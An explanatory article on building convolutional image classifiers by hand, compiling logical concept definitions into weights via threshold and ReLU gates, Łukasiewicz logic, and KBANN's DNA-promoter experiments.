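# Convolutional image classifiers built by hand from symbolic concept definitions

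## Convolutional networks and the idea of writing their weights

A convolutional neural network is a computer program that classifies images by passing them through layers of simple arithmetic. Its output depends on a long list of numbers, called weights and biases. Almost everyone who builds such a network uses an optimisation procedure to find these numbers from labelled example images. In a much smaller body of work, a person defines a visual concept, writes the definition as a logical rule, and translates the rule into weights and biases. The finished network applies the rule to pixels without any training.

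Building a classifier by hand starts with a *concept definition*, a logical rule that specifies which parts, in which arrangement, make an image region an instance of the concept. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026), a robotics textbook, describes a bike as an object with wheels, a frame and handlebars. It uses this example to explain the "bag of visual words", an older recognition method that counts the parts in a picture and compares the counts with those of known pictures. Because the counts leave out position, a dismantled bike and a whole one can have the same counts. A concept definition must also include the arrangement of the parts, which for a bike is two wheels side by side, the frame between them, and the handlebars above the front wheel.

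People define less tidy concepts in a similar form. *Agile Deliberation* (2025) describes a system for classifying images by subjective concepts. It includes instructions for splitting a composite concept into at most two necessary conditions that are together logically equivalent to it. The system then retrieves borderline images and uses the user's verdicts on them to refine the definition. Turning such a definition into a network's weights requires some knowledge of what the weights do.

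### What the network computes

To a network, an image is a grid of numbers. In an ordinary greyscale image each number, or pixel, runs from 0 for black to 255 for white, as Birchfield (2026) explains in the lecture notes *Introduction to Computer Vision*. A colour image is three such grids, one each for red, green and blue. The example here is simpler, a binary image in which 1 stands for ink and 0 for paper. It shows a letter L on a grid of six pixels by six, with dots in place of the zeros:

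```
. . . . . .
. 1 . . . .
. 1 . . . .
. 1 . . . .
. 1 1 1 . .
. . . . . .
```

A *filter* is a smaller grid of numbers, and the numbers in it are *weights*. This one has three rows and three columns:

```
-1  1 -1
-1  1 -1
-1  1 -1
```

Lay the filter over the top left corner of the image, multiply each weight by the pixel under it, and add up the nine products. Then move the filter one pixel to the right and do the same, and so on along every row. This sliding operation is *convolution*. (In mathematics, convolution flips the filter first. Neural network libraries skip the flip and keep the name.) A 3×3 filter fits into a 6×6 image in four positions across and four down, so the result is a grid of sixteen sums:

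```
2 -2  0  0
3 -3  0  0
2 -3  0 -1
1 -2  0 -1
```

The largest sum is 3, in the window over rows 2 to 4 and columns 1 to 3, where the upright of the L lies under the middle column of the filter. When the window moves one step to the right, the same three pixels fall under weights of −1 and the sum drops to −3. The negative weights distinguish the upright from a solid patch of ink, which scores 3 − 6 = −3 but would also score 3 without them.

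Two more operations complete the layer. The *bias* is a single number that the layer adds to every sum. With a bias of −2, the 3 becomes 1, the 2s become 0 and everything else is negative. *ReLU*, short for rectified linear unit, then replaces every negative number with zero and leaves the others alone: ReLU(x) = max(0, x). One position survives (dots again stand for zeros):

```
. . . .
1 . . .
. . . .
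. . . .
```

This grid is a *feature map*. Its 1 marks the place where the image contains a vertical stroke three pixels tall with paper on both sides. The filter is therefore a *part detector*, which means a filter, hand-set or learned, whose output is high where a given image part is present. For an image X, a filter F with h rows and w columns, and a bias b, *Machine learning development for quantum computing and neutrino physics* (2026) gives the general formula, which with ReLU reads:

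Y(i, j) = ReLU( b + Σᵤ Σᵥ F(u, v) · X(i + u − 1, j + v − 1) ), where u runs from 1 to h and v from 1 to w.

The same nine weights and one bias serve all sixteen positions. A layer with a separate weight between each of the 36 pixels and each of the 16 outputs would need 576 weights, and anyone writing them by hand would have to describe a vertical stroke sixteen times. Because the weights are shared, shifting the image also shifts the feature map, a symmetry described in *Generalisation in Neural Networks Does not Require Feature Overlap* (2021). Birchfield demonstrates the effect with networks trained to tell a plus sign from a circle. The shapes were near the centre in the training images and near the corners in the test images. A network without shared filters classified 73.3% of the test images correctly, while a convolutional network classified all of them correctly.

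One filter detects one kind of part, so a layer normally has several filters, each producing its own feature map, or *channel*. Suppose the layer has a second filter for horizontal strokes, with a row of 1s between two rows of −1s. Over the foot of the L, its sum is only 2 because the window also includes a pixel of the upright, just above the left end of the foot, which subtracts 1. With a bias of −2, the filter would not respond to the foot. With a bias of −1, it responds there but also one step to the right, where the window contains only two pixels of the foot and the sum is again 2. It would also respond to an isolated dash two pixels long. Anyone who sets weights by hand has to decide case by case what counts as a horizontal stroke.

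A filter in the next layer covers all the channels of the previous layer. If those channels are the vertical-stroke map and the horizontal-stroke map, a 3×3 filter has 18 weights, nine for each map, and adds all the products into one sum. A second-layer filter can therefore combine parts, for example by giving a high output where a vertical stroke lies above and to the left of a horizontal one.

*Pooling* makes the maps smaller. The common form, 2×2 max pooling, divides a map into two-by-two blocks and keeps the largest number in each. The vertical-stroke map above shrinks to four numbers, with a 1 in the upper left and 0 elsewhere. If the L moves one pixel to the right, its response moves from the first column of the map to the second, which is in the same block, so the pooled map doesn't change. If the L moves two pixels, the 1 appears in the upper right instead. *Global* max pooling keeps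 only one number per channel, so the result, in Birchfield's account, depends on which filters fired but not on where they fired. A concept definition's rules about arrangement depend on positions, so a layer that tests the arrangement has to come before any pooling that discards them.

The region of the original image that can affect a given number is its *receptive field*. It is 3×3 pixels for the first feature map, 4×4 after 2×2 pooling, and 8×8 after another 3×3 filter. A first-layer filter cannot cover a wheel forty pixels across, so a detector for a part that large has to be built over several layers, which combine edges into arcs and arcs into a ring.

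The last step is the *read-out*. The network lines up the remaining numbers in one row (here eight, four from each channel), multiplies each by a weight, and adds the products and a bias to get the score for a class. For the letter L, a designer would put positive weights on "vertical stroke, upper left" and "horizontal stroke, lower left" and zero on the other six. With suitable weights and threshold, a sum like this can act as a logical AND, and the whole method of compiling rules depends on this.

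### Two ways to get the numbers

The usual way is training. The designer chooses the number and size of the layers and fills the filters with random values. At that stage, as *Learning to Play* (2026) puts it, the filters are "empty", and they take on their roles as detectors of edges, curves, eyes or mouths only later. The network then processes labelled images, and a formula called the loss measures how far its scores are from the right answers. For each weight w, a procedure called back-propagation works out how much the loss L would change if w changed slightly, and *gradient descent* moves the weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss:

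w ← w − η · ∂L/∂w

Here η is the step size. The cycle repeats over many thousands of examples or more. AlexNet, the network whose success in 2012 made this approach dominant in computer vision, has about 60 million weights and biases. It was trained on roughly 1.2 million images in 1,000 categories. Each label names only the image's category, and no step of the procedure assigns a part such as a wheel or a handlebar to a particular filter.

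The other way is to set the weights by hand. Here, *hand-set weights* are weights chosen by a person, a formula or a language model's reasoning, rather than by an optimiser run on examples. Around 1970, engineers designed the filters of the first such layered networks by hand, modelling them on the visual system of mammals. Networks that learned their filters came about a decade later. Image processing has continued to use hand-set filters. The Sobel kernel, for example, is a 3×3 filter that people designed long ago to find edges, and Birchfield uses it unchanged as a convolutional layer. The first layers of trained networks often learn very similar filters, whatever the task.

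That resemblance stops at the first layer, and weights in later layers are mostly harder to read. *Visualizing Weights* (Voss, Cammarata and colleagues, 2021) compares the weights of a trained network to the machine code of a large program without its source code. First-layer weights connect directly to red, green and blue, so they can be printed as small pictures. A deeper weight connects one channel to another, and it can't be interpreted until someone has worked out what both channels respond to. Often the connection that matters runs through several layers, and multiplying the layers together can mislead. In one of the paper's examples, certain earlier channels excite a boundary detector in one context and inhibit it in another. The two effects cancel in the combined weights, so the channels appear to have no influence. There are also very many weights, including a long tail of small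 ones that may or may not matter. A trained network also tends to spread each feature over many units and use each unit for many features, so a single weight seldom has a meaning of its own.

A recent experiment suggests how hard it is to read a network's weights. In *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights*, Ahmed (2026) gave the language model Claude Opus 5.5 every weight of several small convolutional networks as plain text, about 125,000 numbers for each, with no tools and no way to run the networks. The networks had the architecture described above, with three rounds of 3×3 convolution, ReLU and 2×2 max pooling. The model calculated accurately at the two ends of the network but, by its own account, only sampled the middle. It mistook a network that classified satellite photographs with 99.57% accuracy for an animal classifier, and it labeled an output "frog"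 when the feature supporting that output responds mostly to trees. Ahmed tested only one model, mostly in single runs, so the result is only evidence that the task is difficult.

Hand-set weights look different from trained ones. *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* (Goworek, Hickey and colleagues, 2026) examines small networks for the video game Breakout whose weights two language models wrote directly, without training. These networks are fully connected and choose moves rather than classify images, but the contrast carries over. The two written networks have only 4% and 6% of their weights set, with median sizes of 10 and 30. In a network trained by reinforcement learning for the same game, nearly all the weights are in use and the median size is 0.08. The sparser written network uses 6 of the 32 units in its first layer. Two track which way the ball is moving and four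 predict the column where it will land, which matches the design the language model described when it wrote the weights. A glance can be enough to tell the two kinds of network apart. The *jane street puzzle blog* (2026) recounts how the whole-number weights of an unexplained network, released as a puzzle by the trading firm Jane Street, were a strong sign that somebody had built it by hand.

People and language models have written working weights for small networks whose task can be spelled out. *Reading Made-Up Minds*, an undated essay on interpretability, therefore concedes too much when it grants the old objection that nobody can write a network's weights by hand. The objection does hold for large language models, the essay's main subject. The essay also rightly distinguishes being unable to write something from being unable to understand it.

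### Fixed architecture, fixed weights, fixed rules

"Built by hand" and "interpretable by construction" can describe three kinds of network. These kinds differ in which parts a person supplies and which are learned in training.

| Arrangement | Layers and connections | Weights of the part detectors | Rule that combines the parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed architecture | by hand | by training | by training |
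| Fixed rule above learned detectors | by hand | by training | by hand |
| Fixed weights | by hand | by hand | by hand |

Every convolutional network has a designed architecture, which fixes the layers, the filter sizes and the connections but not the concepts the network will recognize. Ahmed trained the same architecture on photographs of animals and vehicles and, separately, on Japanese characters, and got a working classifier each time. Some architectures constrain the network much more. *A Comprehensive Survey on Self-Interpretable Neural Networks* (Ji, Sun and colleagues, 2025) covers designs that produce an explanation along with each prediction, including networks with slots for named concepts or logical rules. By the survey's definition, gradient descent can train all of these designs end to end, and what fills the slots is learned from data rather than written by the designer.

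A classifier can combine a fixed rule with learned detectors. For example, a person might write that a bicycle is two wheels, a frame and handlebars in a certain arrangement, and then train a wheel detector on labelled pictures of wheels. Anyone can read the rule, but the wheel detector is as hard to read as any other trained network. A related design is the *concept bottleneck model*, a network trained to predict named concepts first, and then the class from those concepts alone. *Interpretable Concept-Based Memory Reasoning* (2024) adds a store of explicit logical rules on top of such concepts, so that people can inspect and verify the rules before using the system. The system also learns these rules during training, rather than having a person write them.

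Fixing a network's weights means that a person or a formula sets every weight from the pixels to the read-out. Some networks do this only in part. Folsom (2021), in *Convolutional Neural Networks with Fixed Weights*, proposes a first layer of five filters calculated from formulas and modelled on the retina and the visual cortex, with two more for colour, and leaves every later layer to learning. Others fix all the weights but don't start from a definition. *Analytical Calculation of Weights Convolutional Neural Network* (2025) aims for formulas that yield a working classifier without training, but it describes the network as remembering the images it is to recognise. Its weights store images, so nobody has to define what makes something an instance of the class.

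The subject here is fixed weights derived from a concept definition. *Compiling* means translating a rule into weights and biases by a fixed procedure, without fitting to data. Either a person or a language model can carry out the procedure. The language model has itself been trained, but no optimiser adjusts the weights of the network it writes. The approach is demanding because a rule such as "two wheels and a frame" doesn't describe pixels, and a network with no trained part can't learn from data what a wheel looks like. Somebody has to supply the *grounding*, which ties each symbol in the rule to the pixel patterns it stands for, as numbers in filters like the 3×3 one above.

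## How a weighted sum computes AND, OR and NOT

Warren McCulloch, a neurophysiologist, and Walter Pitts, a logician, were the first to treat weighted sums as logic. *A Logical Calculus of the Ideas Immanent in Nervous Activity* (McCulloch and Pitts, 1943) describes an idealised nerve cell that either fires or doesn't. It fires when enough of its excitatory inputs fire together, unless an inhibitory input is active. They drew small nets of such cells for "A or B", "A and B" and "A and not B", and proved that every expression built from these pieces has a net. One of their examples is the illusion that a cold object feels hot when it touches the skin for a moment, though it feels cold with longer contact. They wrote each sensation as a formula over the firing of heat and cold receptors at successive moments, then compiled the formulas into a net bracket by bracket, working outwards, just as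 an image classifier can be compiled from formulas over image parts.

The McCulloch-Pitts cell differs from a modern unit in how it handles negation. McCulloch and Pitts showed that inhibition doesn't have to be an absolute veto, because nets in which it only raises the threshold, as a negative weight does, are equivalent. They also showed that their nets cannot compute a plain NOT, because nothing in the net can fire when no input fires. A bias removes this limit because it doesn't depend on the inputs.

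### Settings for a threshold unit

A *threshold unit* outputs 1 when its weighted input sum exceeds a threshold θ, and 0 otherwise. Equivalently, it adds a bias of −θ to the sum and compares the result with zero. Suppose the unit has n inputs, each 0 or 1, all with the same positive weight ω. If t inputs are true, the sum is tω, so the output depends only on t.

An AND of n inputs has to separate the sum when all n are true, nω, from the sum when n − 1 are true, (n − 1)ω, so its threshold is the midpoint, (n − ½)ω. An OR has to separate one true input from none, so its threshold is ½ω. Both are cases of the *k-of-n rule*, which is true when at least k of its n conditions are true and has the threshold (k − ½)ω. For example, if the four conditions for a bike are two wheels, a frame and handlebars, a 3-of-4 unit has the threshold 2.5ω and still recognises the bike when one part is hidden. Writing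 that rule with AND and OR requires listing four groups of three parts. A 5-of-10 rule would require 252 groups of five, but a single threshold unit can compute it.

Any threshold between (k − 1)ω and kω gives the right answers on exact inputs. The midpoint is the best choice because it maximises the smallest *margin*, the distance between a unit's input sum and its threshold, which is how much error the sum can absorb. The distances from the threshold to the two neighbouring sums add up to ω, so the smaller one is at most ω/2, and it reaches ω/2 only at the midpoint. A larger ω widens the margin but multiplies every error in the inputs by the same factor, so it doesn't protect against a faulty part detector. The size of ω matters more for the sigmoid units, smooth versions of the threshold unit, that Towell and Shavlik build from rules in *Knowledge-Based Artificial Neural Networks*.

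A negated input has the weight −ω. The condition "not x" then adds 0 to the sum when it is true and −ω when it is false, which in both cases is ω less than a condition without negation adds. With m negated inputs, t true conditions give the sum (t − m)ω, and the threshold becomes (k − m − ½)ω. For "front wheel and back wheel and not engine", n = k = 3 and m = 1, so the threshold is 1.5ω. Two wheels without an engine give 2ω, which passes, and adding an engine lowers the sum to ω, which fails. NOT on its own has the threshold −½ω.

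Unequal weights can express rules that counting the true inputs cannot. AIhub's *TELL* (2025) describes a trainable layer whose rules people can read from its weights, and gives an example unit with weights 5, 2 and 2 and a bias of −2.5. The unit's rule is satisfied when the weights of the true inputs add up to more than 2.5. The first input is enough alone, and the other two are enough together, so the rule is x₁ OR (x₂ AND x₃). The highest sum that should fail is 2 and the lowest that should pass is 4, so changing the bias to −3 would double the smallest gap between a sum and the threshold from 0.5 to 1.

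### The same gates with ReLU

A convolutional layer normally uses ReLU, which has no fixed upper output. AND is still simple:

AND(x₁, …, xₙ) = ReLU(x₁ + … + xₙ − n + 1)

If all n inputs are 1, the output is 1. If exactly one input is 0, the sum inside the brackets is 0, and if more than one is 0, the sum is negative. The output is 0 in both cases.

The obvious formula for OR, ReLU(x + y), gives 2 when both inputs are true. That surplus causes errors further on. Suppose the next unit computes "(x or y) and z" as ReLU((x + y) + z − 1). With x and y true and z false, it outputs 2 + 0 − 1 = 1, although the rule is false. OR therefore needs a cap:

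OR(x, y) = ReLU(x + y) − ReLU(x + y − 1)

When the sum s exceeds 1, ReLU(s) and ReLU(s − 1) rise together, so their difference stays at 1. This cap takes two ReLU units, which the next layer combines with weights of 1 and −1. The same construction computes any k-of-n rule as ReLU(s − k + 1) − ReLU(s − k). Zhang and Bölcskei (2024), in *Extracting Formulae in Many-Valued Logic from Deep Neural Networks*, compute OR with only one ReLU, as 1 − ReLU(1 − x − y). The ReLU term computes "neither x nor y", and subtracting it from 1 negates that.

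NOT x is 1 − x, which the next layer can compute without a separate unit. Where that layer would multiply x by a weight w, the designer changes the weight to −w and adds w to the bias. For example, "x and not y" is ReLU(x + (1 − y) − 1), which simplifies to ReLU(x − y).

### XOR and the cost of two layers

Exclusive or, XOR, is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. No single threshold unit computes it. The unit would need weights w₁ and w₂ and a threshold θ that satisfy four conditions:

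- both inputs false: 0 ≤ θ
- only x true: w₁ > θ
- only y true: w₂ > θ
- both true: w₁ + w₂ ≤ θ

Adding the two middle conditions gives w₁ + w₂ > 2θ. Since θ is not negative, 2θ is at least θ, which contradicts the last condition. The same argument applies to a single ReLU, because its output never falls when its sum rises.

A second layer makes it possible to compute XOR. XOR is "x and not y, or y and not x", which is ReLU(x − y) + ReLU(y − x). This OR needs no cap because the two terms are never both true.

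The construction works for every Boolean function, that is, every rule that assigns true or false to each combination of true and false inputs. The designer writes out the truth table, gives each row where the rule is true its own AND unit, with negative weights for the inputs that are false in that row, and joins the units with an OR. The result is an OR of ANDs, or *disjunctive normal form*. McCulloch and Pitts noted that a single neuron can pick out any row except the one where all inputs are false, and adding a bias lets it pick out that row too. Only one row can match at a time, so with ReLU units a plain sum serves as the OR. If the designer merges rows into shorter conditions, several can be true at once and the OR needs its cap again.

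The number of AND units depends on the rule. A truth table with n inputs has 2ⁿ rows, or 1,024 for ten parts. When more than half of the rows are true, the designer can compile the false rows instead and negate the result, so 2ⁿ⁻¹ AND units are always enough. Parity, which is true when an odd number of inputs is true, needs all 2ⁿ⁻¹, or 128 for eight inputs, because no two of its true rows differ in just one input and so none can be merged. With more layers, parity of eight inputs needs only 14 ReLU units, which compute seven XORs arranged as a three-layer binary tree. Definitions of visual concepts rarely need so many units. For example, "two wheels, a frame, and either handlebars or a saddle" needs two ANDs and an OR.

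### When the inputs are graded

A part detector rarely outputs exactly 0 or 1. Suppose its outputs stay between those values, but a part that is present may score as low as 1 − ε. With all n parts present, the sum for an AND with weights of 1 can fall to n − nε. It has to stay above the threshold n − ½, so the unit is reliable only while

nε < ½

For n = 10, ε must be below 0.05. Ten detectors at 0.96 add up to 9.6 and pass the threshold of 9.5. Ten at 0.94 add up to 9.4, so the unit rejects an image in which every part is present and clearly detected. Yet it accepts nine detectors at 1 and one at 0.6, because they also add up to 9.6. The output depends only on the total shortfall, so the unit can't distinguish one doubtful part from ten slightly weak ones.

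An AND tolerates larger errors in the other direction. If one part is missing and its detector outputs ε instead of 0, the sum is at most 9 + ε, which stays below 9.5 for any ε under ½. If outputs never exceed 1, the designer can therefore lower the threshold. A workable threshold exists as long as n − nε is greater than n − 1 + ε, that is, when ε < 1/(n + 1), or about 0.09 for ten inputs. At ε = 0.08, the lowest sum with all parts present is 9.2 and the highest with one missing is 9.08, so the best threshold is 9.14, with a margin of only 0.06.

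An OR can make the opposite mistake and fire when every part is absent. Ten absent parts that each score 0.06 add up to 0.6, which passes the threshold of 0.5. For a k-of-n unit with the midpoint threshold, ε times the larger of k and n − k + 1 must stay below ½. A 5-of-10 rule therefore allows errors up to about 0.083, more than either an AND or an OR of the same ten inputs allows. Summing is impractical for an OR over very many inputs, such as "a wheel somewhere in the image", because a thousand positions would need errors below 0.0005. Max pooling also computes an OR, but it keeps only the largest value, so small errors don't accumulate.

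Splitting a large AND into stages helps if the units are threshold units. For ten inputs, five two-way ANDs each allow ε up to 0.25 and pass exact zeros and ones to a final five-way AND. This uses six units instead of one. Giving each input its own threshold of ½ raises the limit to 0.5 but uses eleven units.

The same trick fails with the plain ReLU formula, because its output is graded too. Ten inputs at 0.95 give 0.5, and ten at 0.9 give 0. Grouping the ten inputs of 0.9 into pairs gives five values of 0.8, which again combine to 0. The shortfalls add up however the designer groups the inputs. A steeper capped unit, ReLU(3x − 1) − ReLU(3x − 2), can clean each input first by turning everything up to ⅓ into 0 and everything from ⅔ into 1. For ten inputs, this adds 20 ReLU units and allows errors up to ⅓.

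### An exact match with Łukasiewicz logic

The ReLU formulas for graded inputs are also the operations of an existing logic. The Polish logician Jan Łukasiewicz developed a logic in the 1920s in which a statement can have any truth value from 0 to 1. Its basic operations are:

- NOT: 1 − x
- AND: max(0, x + y − 1)
- OR: min(1, x + y)

When the inputs are exactly 0 or 1, these operations match ordinary Boolean logic. Values in between can give results that look odd. For example, two inputs of 0.5 give 0 under AND and 1 under OR.

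A neuron matches these operations if its activation is clipped to min(1, max(0, z)) for an input sum z. This is the capped unit, ReLU(z) − ReLU(z − 1). *The logic of neural networks* (Castro and Trillas, 1998) established an equivalence between layered networks and linear combinations of Łukasiewicz formulas. *Reverse Engineering and Symbolic Knowledge Extraction on Łukasiewicz Fuzzy Logics* (Leandro, 2016) gives the rule for single neurons with weights of 1 and −1, in which the bias alone determines whether the neuron is an AND or an OR. The table compares these biases with the thresholds derived above, for n conditions of which m are negated. The k-of-n row assumes exact inputs.

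| Rule | Threshold unit, weights ±ω: threshold | Clipped neuron, weights ±1: bias |
|---|---|---|
| AND | (n − m − ½)ω | m − n + 1 |
| OR | (½ − m)ω | m |
| k-of-n | (k − m − ½)ω | m − k + 1 |
| NOT | −½ω | 1 |

The two columns agree. With ω = 1, the clipped neuron's output passes ½ exactly where the threshold unit switches.

Leandro also found neurons that are neither an AND nor an OR, such as the one with weights −1, 1 and 1 and a bias of 0. When every input is exactly 0 or 1, this neuron is a 2-of-3 rule over "not x₁", x₂ and x₃. Leandro concluded that such networks can express more than Łukasiewicz logic can, but this is true only if each formula may use each input just once. Zhang and Bölcskei proved that every ReLU network with whole-number weights and biases, and with inputs and output between 0 and 1, has an exact Łukasiewicz formula, and that every formula has such a network. Their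 method gives this neuron the formula ((x₃ AND NOT x₁) OR x₂) AND (x₃ OR NOT x₁), which uses x₁ and x₃ twice each.

Compiling a formula into a network is easy, but the formula for an existing network can be very long. By Zhang and Bölcskei's bound, a clipped neuron with ten weights of ±1 may need a formula in which inputs occur up to 1,023 times. In *A Polynomial-Size Logical Twin for Neural Networks*, Preto and Finger (2026) describe each neuron separately and link the descriptions with extra variables, so the size grows only polynomially with the network. They concede that large formulas of this kind are not necessarily readable, and see formal verification as a more immediate use. In *Complete Identification of Deep ReLU Networks through Łukasiewicz Logic*, Zhang and Bölcskei (2026) proved that, apart from degenerate cases, two networks with whole-number weights compute the same function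 exactly when the axioms of Łukasiewicz logic can turn one network's formula into the other's.

In *Łukasiewicz Neural Networks Extended* (September 2026), Leandro applies the approach to residual networks, in which a shortcut adds a layer's input to its output. The unit where the two paths meet has two inputs, both with weight 1. It computes AND with a bias of −1 and OR with a bias of 0, whatever the layer computes. This guarantee covers only that unit, not the layer. Leandro trained such networks on six standard datasets and pushed their weights towards whole numbers. Only one run, on a small artificial problem, gave a formula that was exact throughout. It classified 97.2% of the test cases correctly, against an average of 71.4% over the ten runs on that problem. In that network both paths carried the same value, so the unit computed "y and y" and added nothing.

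### A gate that training can adjust

Whole-number weights are no obstacle for a person who writes them down, but they are for gradient descent with its small steps. An exact AND also outputs 0 for nearly all its inputs, so the layers below it get almost no signal about how to improve. The *semi-symbolic layer*, which Cingillioglu and Russo (2021), in *pix2rule*, introduced, leaves the weights free and calculates the bias from them:

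β = δ · (max|wᵢ| − Σ|wᵢ|)

Inputs run from −1 for false to 1 for true, so a negative weight negates its input without changing the bias formula. The activation is tanh, a smooth curve from −1 to 1. At δ = 0 the unit is an ordinary neuron. During training δ moves gradually to 1, which makes the unit an AND, or to −1, which makes it an OR. A layer of ANDs followed by a layer of ORs then learns rules in disjunctive normal form.

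For equal weights, the formula gives the midpoint again. With n weights of size w, the sum is nw when every condition is true and (n − 2)w when one is false, since changing an input from 1 to −1 lowers the sum by 2w. The midpoint of these two sums is (n − 1)w, and at δ = 1 the formula gives β = −(n − 1)w.

The AND can fail when the weights are unequal. For example, with weights of 6, 6 and 2, β = 6 − 14 = −8. If only the third condition is false, the total is 6 + 6 − 2 − 8 = 2, which is positive, so the rule is wrongly evaluated as true. The same error occurs when the only false condition has a weight less than half the largest. Using the smallest non-zero weight in the formula instead of the largest would fix this.

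Cingillioglu and Russo make the weights equal in magnitude only after training, when they remove the unnecessary ones and set the rest to 6 or −6. This step caused almost no loss on symbolic inputs, but it was fragile on images, where the network also had to learn the predicates that the rules use. For networks trained on 1,000 examples of several tasks at once, it reduced median accuracy on unfamiliar shapes from 99% to 55%.

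## Knowledge-based neural networks, from rules to weights

McCulloch and Pitts compiled formulas into nets of threshold units in 1943, and the mathematician Stephen Kleene extended the idea in 1956, but none of them trained the resulting networks. Geoffrey Towell and Jude Shavlik added training in the early 1990s at the University of Wisconsin with KBANN (Knowledge-Based Artificial Neural Networks). They acknowledge that translating rules into units was an old idea.

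KBANN compiles rules into a network's starting weights and then uses examples to correct them, because rules and examples each have practical problems on their own. A hand-written classifier depends on its rules being complete and correct, which they rarely are, and the effect of changing one rule in a large set is hard to predict. A network that learns only from examples needs many of them and can learn coincidental patterns. The first half of KBANN is a complete compiler, and its tests show how compiled rules perform before any training.

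### From rules to a trainable network

The main test was to recognise promoters, short stretches of bacterial DNA that precede genes and to which the protein RNA polymerase binds. The input is a string of 57 letters, each A, G, T or C. The network has one input unit for each possible letter at each position, 228 in all. A colleague derived 14 rules from the biological literature. Four of them, in simplified notation, are:

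```
promoter  if  contact AND conformation
contact   if  minus-35 AND minus-10
minus-10  if  TATAAT starts at position -14
minus-10  if  TATAAT starts at position -13
```

Positions count from the point where the cell starts to copy the gene. "Minus-35" and "minus-10" are the two binding sites, and "conformation" describes the twist of the DNA that brings them into line. These three terms have four alternative patterns each. KBANN turns the rules into a network in seven steps:

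1. Rewrite the rules. Where several rules have the same conclusion, each rule with more than one condition gets an intermediate term of its own. Otherwise a single unit would collect the conditions of all four minus-10 patterns, and half of one pattern plus half of another could activate it.
2. Turn each term into a unit and each condition into a link. The weights are ω, or −ω for a negated condition, and the biases are the midpoint thresholds for AND and OR. Towell and Shavlik use ω = 4.
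3. Number the units by level, which is the length of the longest path down to an input.
4. If the user wants them, add hidden units for useful terms that the rules lack.
5. Add inputs that the rules don't mention but an expert considers relevant.
6. Link each unit to every unit one level below it, with weight zero wherever the rules specify no link.
7. Add a tiny random number to every weight, so that identical units can develop differently.

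The first two steps compile the rules into a network, and the rest prepare it for training. KBANN accepts only rules without variables, so a rule cannot express "TATAAT starts somewhere near here", and the rules above have to repeat the pattern for each of the two positions. A convolutional filter avoids this repetition because it applies the same weights at every position.

A compiled network starts training with outputs close to 0 or 1, even where they are wrong, and these errors can be hard to correct. If an output a should be d, the usual squared error produces a correction proportional to (a − d) · a(1 − a), which almost vanishes when a is near 0 or 1. Towell and Shavlik therefore used cross-entropy, which removes the factor a(1 − a). For an output of 0.01 that should be 1, this makes the correction more than a hundred times larger.

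KBANN can also keep part of the network fixed during training. If the user marks a rule as "definitional", its weights and bias do not change, and its unit receives no links beyond those in the rule. Towell and Shavlik used this for units that only define a term, such as the code letter Y for "C or T".

### The rules before and after training

The test set contains 53 promoters and 53 other sequences. Before training, the rules classify all 106 as non-promoters, so they are right about half of them.

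This comes from the patterns, not the compiler. The patterns list the most common letter at each position and join the letters with AND, but no letter occurs in every promoter. Three letters of the minus-10 pattern, for example, each occur in about 85% of promoters. If they varied independently, only 61% of promoters would have all three, and the rules also require a match to a minus-35 pattern and a conformation pattern.

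Ortega, in *On the Informativeness of the DNA Promoter Sequences Domain Theory*, showed how much of the failure comes from the ANDs by removing the conformation condition and turning each remaining pattern into a k-of-n rule that tolerates a fixed number of mismatches. With two mismatches allowed, the rules classify 99 of the 106 sequences correctly without training. In a compiled network, this relaxation changes only the biases of the pattern units, from (n − ½)ω to (n − 2½)ω. The table compares Ortega's counts with those on the data set's page, *Molecular Biology (Promoter Gene Sequences)* (Harley, Reynolds and Noordewier, 1987).

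| Classifier | Fitted to examples by an algorithm | Errors in 106 |
|---|---|---|
| Rules as written | no | 53 |
| Rules without conformation | no | 49 |
| The same, one mismatch allowed | no | 28 |
| The same, two mismatches allowed | no | 7 |
| The same, three mismatches allowed | no | 16 |
| O'Neill's filters, refined by hand | no | 12 |
| KBANN after training | yes | 4 |
| Network trained by plain backpropagation | yes | 8 |
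| Nearest neighbour | yes | 13 |
| ID3 decision tree | yes | 19 |

The trained classifiers were tested on each sequence after learning from the other 105. Ortega's seven errors are not directly comparable, because Ortega chose two mismatches using the same 106 sequences. Dropping conformation also relied on hindsight, since earlier trained systems had stopped using it. But when Ortega chose the number of mismatches on 85 sequences and tested it on the other 21, accuracy averaged 92.5%, and choosing it on only ten sequences gave 88.7%. Fully trained systems of the time reached about 93%.

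If a concept definition will be used without training, the choice between AND and k-of-n can matter more than the list of conditions. The same minus-35 and minus-10 patterns gave 57 correct answers with AND and 99 with k-of-n. But the rules can also be too loose. With four mismatches allowed, they accept 44 of the 53 non-promoters.

Training still improved on the loosened rules, and starting from the rules was better than starting from random weights. KBANN needed only about 15 training examples to come within five percentage points of its final error rate, while a plain network needed more than 50. To find out why, Towell and Shavlik kept the compiled network's layers and links but replaced its weights and biases with random numbers. This removed the advantage, so the layout alone doesn't explain the faster learning.

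They also tested KBANN with deliberately damaged rules. It still beat a plain network when they added one irrelevant condition for every two original ones, but not when they reversed 30% of the conditions. They concluded that a rule-writer should include any condition that might be useful. This advice assumes training, which can shrink the weight of a useless condition. In an AND with fixed weights, every extra condition makes the rule stricter, so an irrelevant one causes misses.

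KBANN's second test gave a less clear result. The task was to find splice junctions, the boundaries between the parts of a DNA sequence that a cell keeps and the parts it cuts out. The untrained rules classified 61% of the examples correctly, again mostly by rejecting sequences without a boundary. They found 40% of one kind of boundary and 3% of the other. The UCI Machine Learning Repository's *Molecular Biology (Splice-junction Gene Sequences)* reports that after training, KBANN had a lower error rate than plain backpropagation on one kind of boundary (8.5% against 10.8%) and a higher one on the other (7.6% against 5.7%). Weighted by how common the classes are, the overall error rates are about 6.3% for KBANN and 6.8% for backpropagation. With more than 2,000 training examples, the plain network was ahead by two percentage points.

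### How truth fades in sigmoid units

Backpropagation requires units whose output changes smoothly, so KBANN uses the sigmoid function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z), where z is the weighted sum of the inputs minus the threshold. The output approaches 0 and 1 but never reaches them. When all n inputs of an AND are exactly 1, z is nω − (n − ½)ω = ω/2 for any n. With ω = 4, the output is σ(2), or about 0.88.

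This is close enough to 1 to read as true, but the next unit receives 0.88 instead of 1. For an AND over five such units:

z = 4 × (5 × 0.88 − 4.5) ≈ −0.38, and σ(−0.38) ≈ 0.41

(The first result uses the unrounded value 0.8808.) The output is below ½, so it counts as false although every condition holds. An AND over four such units outputs 0.52, just above the threshold. Stacking two-input ANDs also lowers the output. If every input is true, the first level outputs 0.88, the second 0.74 and the third 0.48.

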